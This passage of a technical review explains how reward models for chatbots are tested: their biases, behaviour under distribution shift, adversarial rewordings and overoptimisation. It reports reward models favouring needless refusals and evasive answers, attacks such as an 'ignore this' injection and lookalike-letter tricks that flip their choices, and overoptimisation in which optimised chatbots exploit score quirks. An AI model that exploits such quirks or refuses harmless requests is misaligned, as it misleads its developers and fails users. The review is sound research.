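But a majority of three people is unreliable. If 60% of people prefer one version, a majority of three randomly chosen people will prefer it only 65% of the time. A perfect predictor of the average person would then disagree with the recorded majority on 35% of such pairs. The differences in overall rates are better evidence of an added bias than disagreements on individual pairs, because chance errors in the majorities partly cancel out over 100 pairs.

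Annotators favored jargon only slightly in the training data, choosing the answer that used it 54.4% of the time when the other did not. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the edited pairs and at 0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that training amplifies slight patterns in the data. That is plausible, but this part of the evidence is correlational. Establishing it would require varying the pattern in the training data and retraining the model.

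Their attempted fix comes closer to such a test. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on these pairs. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change on RewardBench. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had favoured lists and flattery no more than people did, so the fix left them favouring both too little.

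### When one correction feeds another bias

Even a correction of the right size can cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on free-form trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

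A likely link is hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. A small calculation shows how the pressure moves. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves across a chatbot's answers, and training limits how far the chatbot can drift from its original behaviour, with β as the strength of the limit. Training then changes average confidence by

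(variance of confidence × its weight in the score + covariance of confidence and length × weight of length) / β

Suppose both weights, both variances and β are 1, and the covariance is −0.5 because longer answers hedge more. Training then raises confidence and length by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each. If length is removed from the score, training instead raises confidence by 1 and lowers length by 0.5. Confidence rises more, even though its own weight hasn't changed, because the score no longer rewards longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

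If length and confidence were unrelated in this chatbot's answers, the covariance would be 0 and the correction wouldn't affect confidence. The correction's effect therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. Testers have to examine the answers a chatbot gives after training or best-of-n selection. The team recommends using at least two different chatbots and tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

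Few researchers have done this. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, five show quality falling in at least one setting, two of them in the team's own re-tests. Another 12 report better answers after training or selection, but don't track enough other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 don't measure whether answers improve after training or selection.

One re-test involved a method that removes the overall trend of scores with length. On a set of general requests, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But the pooled figure hid an overcorrection within prompts, where the four strongest models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in size than before the correction.

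The main experiment's penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens is very large on a Bradley-Terry scale, where a lead of 8 points means 99.97% of people would choose the higher-scored answer. A milder penalty might do far less harm. The trivia result may have a simpler cause than a shift towards confidence, since a chatbot trained to be brief has less room to work towards an answer. Flattery didn't change significantly in these runs, but it could still matter elsewhere. In a separate sample of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

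### Scoring every one-word answer

Researchers who choose features in advance can miss the ones they didn't think of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 per model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

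Of two models from the same developer, one gave its top scores to variants of "love" and the other to "freedom". Across the ten models, words with positive associations scored higher, and scores differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. When the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, this pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The team compares this with a known effect in people, who weigh good features more when choosing an option and bad features more when rejecting one. Annotators nearly always have to pick the better answer rather than the worse one, and the team suspects that this makes reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers.

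Common words also tended to score higher. After allowing for positive and negative associations, this was statistically clear in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Because the prompt stays the same and only the word changes, the word must cause the difference in score. It is less certain which property of the word matters, since common words differ from rare ones in many ways.

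The team compared the scores with human judgements from a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Over about 7,500 items, the Kendall correlation between a model's ranking and the human one averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.29 means that the model and humans put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models agreed on about 78% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it around 320th on average. The models ranked feelings such as "Unconditional love" very high and technology much lower than people did.

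The comparison isn't quite fair to the models. The site's visitors saw pictures, volunteered their time and may not resemble the wider public. They also answered "Which do you rank higher?" rather than a request for the greatest thing ever. The team reports closer agreement on the 100 items people ranked highest (0.19) than on the lowest 100 (0.08), but this is weak evidence of a difference because chance can easily move a Kendall correlation by 0.13 with 100 items. Range restriction would make both figures lower than 0.29 anyway.

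### Values from the base model

The split between "love" and "freedom" matches the language model each reward model was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, extended the test to 54 versions of the question and used psychologists' word lists for two groups of values. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "love". Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words in Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in Llama-based models.

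The language models showed the same split before any reward training, in the probabilities they gave to these words. This suggests that the split comes from the starting model, but released reward models differ in many other ways too. The team therefore trained its own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. This is causal evidence that the starting model shapes the scores, although the two starting models also differed somewhat in size.

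Training on about 100,000 preference pairs or more largely closed the gap between Llama and Gemma in these experiments. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both after that much data. Another developer's models still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training deliberately preserved the original model's ability to write text. All of these runs used far fewer than the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2, so larger datasets may remove more of the difference.

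Two reward models trained on the same human choices can still rank "freedom" and "love" differently, and when they do, at least one of them departs from what people in general would say. Preference data cover only some judgements, and the rest depend on the base model. Open-ended prompts allow such differences because nothing in the task rules out either answer.

### Harmful requests and needless refusals

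Helpfulness and safety can conflict, which is why Llama 2's developers trained a separate reward model for each. A refusal, for example, is harmless but unhelpful. Suppose that a score equals helpfulness minus harm, that a full answer to any request has a helpfulness of 3, and that a refusal scores 0. If the estimated harm is 5 for instructions to build a bomb and 1 for advice on killing an enemy in a video game, the instructions score −2, below a refusal, and the advice scores 2, above one. But if the model reacts to the word "kill" and estimates the harm at 5 in both cases, it will favour a needless refusal to the video game question. Reducing the weight on harm enough to prevent that refusal would also make the bomb instructions score above a refusal.

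A fair test therefore needs both kinds of request. RM-Bench includes 284 harmful prompts, where a refusal should beat an answer from a chatbot without safety training, and 157 that only sound harmful, where a helpful answer should beat a refusal from an over-cautious GPT-4o. The top 20 reward models of 2024 were right in 79% to 96% of the safety comparisons, against 56% to 79% for chat. The safety comparisons are easier because a refusal looks different from a compliant answer, whereas a single false statement in a paragraph is harder to find. Combining the two sets of prompts into one figure can also hide a bias towards refusing, because a reward model that always favoured refusals would be right on 64% of the 441 prompts. Testing only the harmful requests would be worse, because WildReward's label correction would then have seemed to have no drawback.

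Christian and colleagues found another form of caution in how reward models score single-word answers. Evasive replies such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well both when the question asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst. They also searched for longer answers that one 2-billion-parameter model would score highly, swapping tokens step by step. For the worst thing ever, the search produced text that stressed how subjective the question was. Giving higher scores to answers that avoid a harmless question can encourage evasion, even if the reward model handles outright refusals correctly.

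More worryingly, the same study found that reward models gave low scores to some terms for minority groups. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but around 6,600th in the models' average ranking, and "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens in one model's vocabulary as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect that harmlessness training is the cause, because words for minority groups appear often in the hateful answers that annotators reject and less often in ordinary ones. They didn't test this explanation, which would require training two otherwise identical reward models, one with harmlessness data and one without, and comparing their scores for the same words.

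## How scores hold up on unfamiliar prompts and answers

Developers use reward models on material that wasn't in the training data and often differs in kind from it, which is called distribution shift. The people whose opinions the score should reflect can change, as can the prompts, the answers, and the wording or language of either. Fein and colleagues' story model did well on new Reddit stories but was close to chance on most other texts. Several of these things changed at once in that comparison, so we can't tell which changes lowered its accuracy. Tests that change one thing at a time are more useful.

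### New raters

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 69.6% of the new group's choices and 72.4% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied training data. Two labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a new labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller could.

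But OpenAI had hired both the old and new labellers through a screening process that favoured people who agreed with its researchers, and had given them all the same instructions. The test shows that scores carry over to new people from the same pool, which is much easier than carrying over to a different population.

Later tests changed the raters and other conditions at the same time. Skywork-Reward-V2 was about four points less accurate on real users' choices than on its developers' own held-out judgements, but the users also wrote different prompts and followed no guideline. Accuracy can also fall because the new raters agree less with one another, which lowers the highest accuracy any model could reach. A fair test would have both populations judge the same answers, then compare the model's accuracy in each population with the accuracy of always picking the answer most of its members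 prefer.

### New prompts and new answers

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and answers separately to find out which change does more harm. They took a small reward model trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of Reddit posts and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

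| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the summaries lowered the reward model's accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts, and only translating the summaries made calibration worse. Some of the loss may come from the machine translation itself, which can blur the differences between two summaries.

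The team then damaged English text by inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With light damage to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and the model ended up better calibrated than on the original text, mainly because it had little confidence in choices that were often wrong.

Damage to the posts mattered less. Even when random words replaced the whole post, accuracy fell less than LeVine and colleagues expected. This apparent robustness is a concern, because nobody can check whether a summary is faithful without reading the post. A model that still picks the preferred summary when the post is gibberish must be judging largely from the summaries alone, so it might well favour a fluent summary of the wrong post.

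They also tried to detect unfamiliar cases from the scores alone, using this measure, which is higher when both scores are low:

−log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If we pick one familiar and one unfamiliar case at random, the measure identifies the unfamiliar one 73% of the time for translated summaries and 63% for translated posts. Guessing would give 50%. These weak results aren't surprising, because the measure depends on the overall level of a prompt's scores, which pairwise training doesn't constrain.

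*Generalization Analogies*, another test from 2023, had more encouraging results on new prompts. It covers 69 shifts, and reward models built on Llama did remarkably well even on the extreme ones. This was partly because they tended to give higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability, which works on almost any topic. This tendency is less helpful when the prompt asks for something unusual. For example, the reward models often failed when a prompt offered $100 for an incorrect answer.

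Newer studies search for difficult cases automatically. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them harder and less familiar, then collected five chatbot answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They compared ten reward models two at a time, each time selecting the ten pairs of answers on which the two models disagreed most. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which answer in each pair was better.

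The resulting ranking differed a lot from the one on RewardBench 2. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs, and the Llama-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 came last, at 24.9%. However, these figures don't estimate accuracy on ordinary prompts. The ten rates average 50%, as we would expect if the two models in each contest scored opposite answers higher, so that only one of them could agree with Claude. Luo and colleagues also put the models on a common scale using each one's highest and lowest scores, so a single extreme score can change which pairs enter the test. Many of the original benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, so the ranking may not apply to open-ended prompts.

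### Why scores can ignore the prompt

A pairwise label records which of two answers won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training loss doesn't identify which qualities decided the choice or how much each one mattered, so the model has to infer them from patterns across the data. If the model relies on length, for example, it will fail on new data where length and quality are unrelated.

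The most general shortcut is to score the answers without using the prompt. Each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so the training data rarely include the same two answers with another prompt that would reverse the preference. The model can therefore reduce its loss by learning which answer looks better in general.

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took answer pairs that QRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, had trained on, and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred near their original values.

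This seems to conflict with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that a prompt's mean score no longer tracked its mean rating once they replaced the prompt with "Please respond". But both results make sense if a mismatched prompt shifts the two scores by about the same amount, which changes their level but hardly affects the gap between them.

A weakness of the swap test is that a random prompt usually makes both answers irrelevant. Given a poem and a recipe as answers to a question about tax, people may choose the better-written one, so a stable gap between the two scores wouldn't be a mistake. A better test uses prompts that both answers could plausibly respond to.

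Mao and colleagues' method takes this into account. They split the score into a part that depends on both the prompt and the answer, and a part that depends on the answer alone:

score(prompt, answer) = prompt-related part + prompt-free part

For a pair of answers, the prompt-free gap, d, is the number that satisfies

average over prompts of sigmoid(score gap − d) = 1/2

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce these two answers. Suppose answer A explains gravity simply and answer B explains it technically. A scores 3 points higher than B when the prompt asks for an explanation for a child, and 1 point higher when it asks for one for a physicist. If both prompts are equally likely, A's general advantage, d, is 2 points, because sigmoid(3 − 2) and sigmoid(1 − 2) average 1/2. Subtracting d leaves prompt-related gaps of 1 and −1, which correctly favor A for the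 child and B for the physicist. But A's general advantage is larger than the gap favoring B, so A still scores higher for the physicist.

To reduce this effect, Mao and colleagues changed the order of the training data. At each step they calculated d for a batch of pairs, with positive values favoring the preferred answer, and trained only on the pairs with smaller values. They put the rest back for later. The model learns little about prompts from a pair with a large d, because the preferred answer already looks better without the prompt.

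The first experiment used data in which the preferred answer was longer in 80% of pairs. With a 1-billion-parameter model, ordinary training averaged 50.6% on RewardBench and the new order averaged 55.8%. A second experiment added copies of half the pairs, with the labels reversed and a request for the longest or shortest possible answer at the end of the prompt. A model that used the prompt could learn from both versions. Ordinary training fell from 52.0% without the copies to 46.4% with them, while the new order reached 51.6% with them. These small models all scored close to chance on average, so the experiments mainly illustrate the mechanism.

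On 300,000 ordinary preference pairs, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 72% to 82%. An earlier method for the same problem reached 77%. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the scores depended more on the prompt. The researchers also acknowledge that real scores may not be a simple sum of two parts.

### Prompts that ask for different styles

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested more directly whether scores depend on the prompt by keeping the answers the same and changing what the user wants. They used 1,097 sets of four answers, covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

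Each set began with an ordinary prompt, which language models answered in four styles. Each style had a level from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, and any two styles had to differ by at least 8 levels in total. A language model then read all four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation where that answer would be the best choice. In one set, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is matched with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a longer, chatty explanation with one from someone running a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per set and 13,164 in all.

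Because each answer is the right choice for one of the prompts, a scorer can't succeed just by recognising good writing. If it always scores the formal definition above the chatty one, it will be right when the lawyer asks but wrong when the workshop leader does. Any scorer that ignores the prompt will therefore get exactly 50% of pairs right if it never gives ties, and will pick the right answer out of four exactly 25% of the time, the same as random guessing on average.

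| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 8B (score only) | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (score only) | 68.0% | 46.6% |
| URM, 8B (score only) | 67.3% | 45.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (score only) | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Tulu 3 reward model, 8B (score only) | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (score only) | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers | 69.8% | 49.3% |
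| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of "yes, this is good" | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each answer from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% |
| Tulu 3 chatbot, 8B (DPO) | 55.4% | 31.1% |

The best reward model clearly uses the prompt, but it still gets three in ten pairs wrong. Its accuracy was 73.1% for chat, 67.7% for writing and 65.9% for reasoning, where answers have less room to differ in style. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 came last in Luo and colleagues' contest but is the second-best score-only model here, so a model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar case evidently may not do well on another.

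The last row shows a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs by a method called DPO, with no separate reward model. Its score for an answer is how much this training raised the answer's log-probability. The weakest DPO model got 54.5%, well below the ordinary Tulu 3 reward model's 62.7%.

RM-Mistral-7B's chance-level accuracy may be due to a technical fault. One of the eight score-only models ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions of a prompt only 0.6% of the time. Random scores would produce matching orders 0.2% of the time, and a scorer that ignored the prompt would produce them every time. If that model was RM-Mistral-7B, as its accuracy suggests, its scores were practically random. Yet RM-Mistral-7B got 62.6% on English creative writing in Ying and colleagues' test. The next-weakest score-only model got 61.9%.

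The low results for models that rate answers from 1 to 10 should also be interpreted cautiously, because Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. A judge that tied 40% of the pairs and guessed the rest would score 30%, which matches their lowest result. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half right, which would give the same judge 50%.

Rewording the prompt especially affected the ranking methods. The best score-only model kept the same order across all three versions of a prompt 58.0% of the time. Qwen3-235B did so only 16.3% of the time when it ranked the four answers together, although it was about as accurate. This measure is strict because a single swap between two close answers counts as a failure. The researchers also shuffled the answers before each ranking, so some of the instability may come from the order in which the answers were presented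 rather than the wording.

The test has no human result to compare with. Language models wrote the prompts and answers, and two of them checked that the prompts and answers matched, with a third settling disagreements. People inspected 20% of the data, but Zhou and Li don't report how often people would choose the intended answer. Someone who asks for a precise legal definition might still prefer a fuller one. A scorer that ignores the prompt would get 50%, but we therefore don't know how close to 100% a perfect predictor of people's choices would get.

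### New wording

Small changes in the text can reverse a reward model's choice even when the request and the content stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench. Most of these should not change which answer is better, because they affect both answers equally or alter only the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of three of the ten models before and after some of the changes. The Skywork critic is a generative reward model, and the other two only output scores.

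| Change | Skywork-Reward v0.2, 8B | URM, 8B | Skywork critic, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 85% → 84% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 85% → 73% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 84% → 60% | 92% → 59% |
| Better answer quoted above the prompt, with a request to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 87% → 44% | 95% → 81% |
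| Formats of right and wrong maths answers swapped | 95% → 73% | 98% → 91% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" added to each line of right code and "good" to wrong code | 93% → 22% | 86% → 15% | 99% → 42% |

The most extreme results come from tricks that ordinary users are unlikely to try. The maths result is more worrying for anyone who relies on benchmarks, because in RewardBench every right maths answer appears in a box and every wrong one follows a heading. A model can therefore score well by recognising the format. The score-only model that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 changes.

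Paraphrasing is the most relevant change for open-ended prompts, and it lowered these three models' results by between 10 and 16 points. Not all of this drop is necessarily a failure, because a language model rewrote both answers and may have removed some of the differences that made one better. The researchers made only small manual checks of whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on human ratings with an extra term in the loss, which penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase:

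loss = (score − rating)² + 10 × (score − score of paraphrase)²

When the researchers changed the text of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3%, and the new model's fell from 90.5% to 82.6%. The new model also handled changes it hadn't been trained on, such as typos, better. But it was less accurate than the standard model on the original pairs in all four categories, and on safety it was also less accurate after the changes (73.1% against 75.3%). A smaller drop in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model has improved.

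### New languages

Translation into French, Spanish or German is an easy test, because language models are trained on a great deal of text in all three. Earlier work suggested that reward models trained on English preferences can often judge answers in other widely used languages. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested reward models in languages with far less text, including Bodo and Santali, both spoken in India.

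In one example, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model scored a safe answer and an unsafe answer to a question about how to hotwire a car. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored −3.64 and the unsafe one scored −2.45. Across many answers, the scores of safe and unsafe ones were clearly separate in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo.

Collecting enough preference data in Bodo would be expensive, so Ghosal and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and added examples to its input. They put a good and a bad answer from a related language with more data, such as Hindi, before the prompt. They trained a search model to choose examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones. This improved accuracy over using no examples by 12.8% in Bodo with a 3-billion-parameter reward model and by 24.2% in Santali with an 8-billion-parameter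 one.

These tests use translations of English datasets and keep the original labels. They show whether a reward model's scores still match the preferences raters expressed about the English text, but not whether Bodo speakers share those preferences. Poor translation could also explain part of the overlap, since a garbled safe answer may no longer read as safe. To measure how well scores track average ratings in Bodo, researchers would need Bodo speakers to rate answers written in Bodo.

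### Do generative reward models transfer better?

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to predict text, which might help it with unfamiliar material. Comparing released models can't settle this, because they differ in size and training data. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained generative and non-generative reward models from the same language models, on the same 400,000 preference pairs. Their generative models read two answers and output only the letter A or B, without reasoning.

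The familiar test in the table uses new pairs from the same collection as the training data. The other two tests, RewardBench and a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), come from other sources.

| Model | Familiar test | RewardBench | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, 8B | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Score only with text training, 8B | 72.7% | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Generative, 8B | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
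| GRAM, 8B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Score only, 3B | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Score only with text training, 3B | 65.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Generative, 3B | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |
| GRAM, 3B | 70.6% | 83.6% | 81.9% |

The plain generative models did 1 to 6 points better than the plain score-only models on both unfamiliar tests and 2.5 to 3 points worse on the familiar test. This supports the claim that generative models transfer better. A developer who tests only on data like the training data would therefore choose the wrong model for unfamiliar prompts.

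The reason for the advantage is less clear. The generative models were given both answers side by side, which may have helped, while the score-only models scored each answer separately. One score-only model also improved when it was still trained to write answers while learning to score them, a method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). At 8 billion parameters, this closed more than half of the gap to the plain generative model on RewardBench and most of it on HHH, but at 3 billion it made the results worse.

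GRAM adds two steps to the plain generative model. Before it sees any preferences, it learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which requires no human labels. Without this step, its RewardBench result falls by 3.9 points. It then learns from the preferences with label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. Wang and colleagues show that this is the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty on large gaps:

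loss = −log sigmoid(gap) + 0.1 × gap

The gap is the difference between the model's internal values for the preferred and rejected answers. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(gap) is 0.9, which means a gap of 2.2. Ordinary training would keep widening the gap as long as that reduced the loss, even if it could only do so by relying on a quirk of the training data.

GRAM also needed little data to adapt to a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 comparisons of summaries, it was right 75.6% of the time, close to the 77.8% achieved by a reward model trained on 92,000. For a developer who knows which prompts to expect, a few thousand labels for those prompts may be more useful than a model that transfers well.

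The better transfer comes at a price when the system has to score single answers. GRAM needs a reference answer to compare with, and it makes each comparison in both orders because the position of an answer can affect the verdict:

score = (P(A) with the answer first + P(B) with the answer second) / 2

A conventional reward model scores 16 answers to one prompt by reading each answer once. GRAM has to obtain a reference answer and then make 32 readings of two answers each. GRAM's scores also depend on the reference. If the reference is poor, every decent answer will score near 1, and the differences between good answers will be hard to see.

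## Whether closer tracking gives better selection and training

In best-of-n selection, closer tracking should help in a simple way. Suppose the scores and ratings of answers to one prompt follow bell curves with a correlation of r, and the ratings have a standard deviation of s. The chosen answer's rating then beats the average by

expected gain = r × s × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve: about 1.0 for 4 draws, 1.8 for 16 and 2.3 for 64. If s is 0.5 points and r is 0.3, picking the best of 16 answers gains 0.27 points, and doubling r doubles the gain. Landesberg's main result for choosing among four answers was roughly in line with this.

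The formula also implies that sampling more answers always helps, however weak the correlation. In practice, quality can stop rising or fall when a developer pushes the score very high, a problem researchers call overoptimisation. Scores that track ratings among ordinary answers may not track them among the unusual answers that score highest.

### Where the gains stop

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect without paying for large numbers of human judgements. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on human choices, and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with these "gold" scores and used most of the pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and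 measured how the gold score changed.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the optimised chatbot's answers. It is 0 if the chatbot hasn't changed. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n selection: gain = d × (a − b × d)

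reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects how fast quality rises at first, and b how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The team fitted both separately for each method. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 in best-of-n selection, the curve peaks at d = 2, where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the KL divergence is 4. Reaching that peak takes about 147 answers per prompt, and the gain is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8 standard deviations of the gold score. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain falls to 0.6.

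Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models reached higher peaks. Reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The study also found weak evidence that a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons predicts how well it withstands optimisation, whatever its size and amount of training data. This supports the idea that closer tracking helps, although the models were tracking a gold reward model rather than people. The gold model also had the same architecture as the smaller ones, so they may have shared some errors that the experiment couldn't reveal.

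Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to results from chatbots trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging their answers. The curve fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so these results don't show which formula is better.

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gain at any n. This peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the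 number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the steeply diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula.

Their theory gives a reason for the diminishing returns. Comparisons only provide information about the answers in them, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly with the number of draws. If true quality has a standard deviation of σ, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a new prompt, then

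gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL divergence, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once the KL divergence exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit. With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the threshold is 6.4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,600 answers. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is mostly useful for deciding how much further to optimise as the data grow.

### Letting real users judge the result

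In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people instead of the gold model. They built Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark of real users' choices on which Skywork-Reward-V2 did well, and tested which of the benchmark's measures predicted the quality of a trained chatbot.

The benchmark has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, with choices by 6,120 people. The answers come from 20 chatbots and the prompts are in more than 121 languages. The team computed several measures from these pairs:

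- Pairwise accuracy, leaving out ties.
- Spearman and Kendall correlations between two rankings of the 20 chatbots, one based on the reward model's scores and one on users' votes.
- The Pearson correlation between each chatbot's win rates against the others according to the reward model and according to users.
- Three measures of confidence, such as whether the reward model separates the chatbots clearly and whether its clear verdicts match the users'.

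Another part of the benchmark has 2,555 prompts on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction following, each with 32 answers that a program can check. The team measured how often right answers scored above wrong ones, and how often the top-scored answer was right as the number of candidates rose to 32.

To see which measures mattered, the team had an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, they paired the top-scored answer to each prompt with another chosen at random and trained a copy of the chatbot on these pairs with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the copies for six days, without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

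| Reward model used for training | Chatbot's Arena rating | Reward model's accuracy on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70B | 1216 | 69% |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 | 62% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | 60% |
| OffsetBias, 8B | 1200 | 64% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 1189 | 61% |
| None (original chatbot) | 1178 | – |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 1176 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 1173 | 56% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | 63% |
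| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 1172 | 61% |

On the usual scale for such ratings, the 44-point gap between the top and bottom copies means users would choose the top one 56% of the time. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement.

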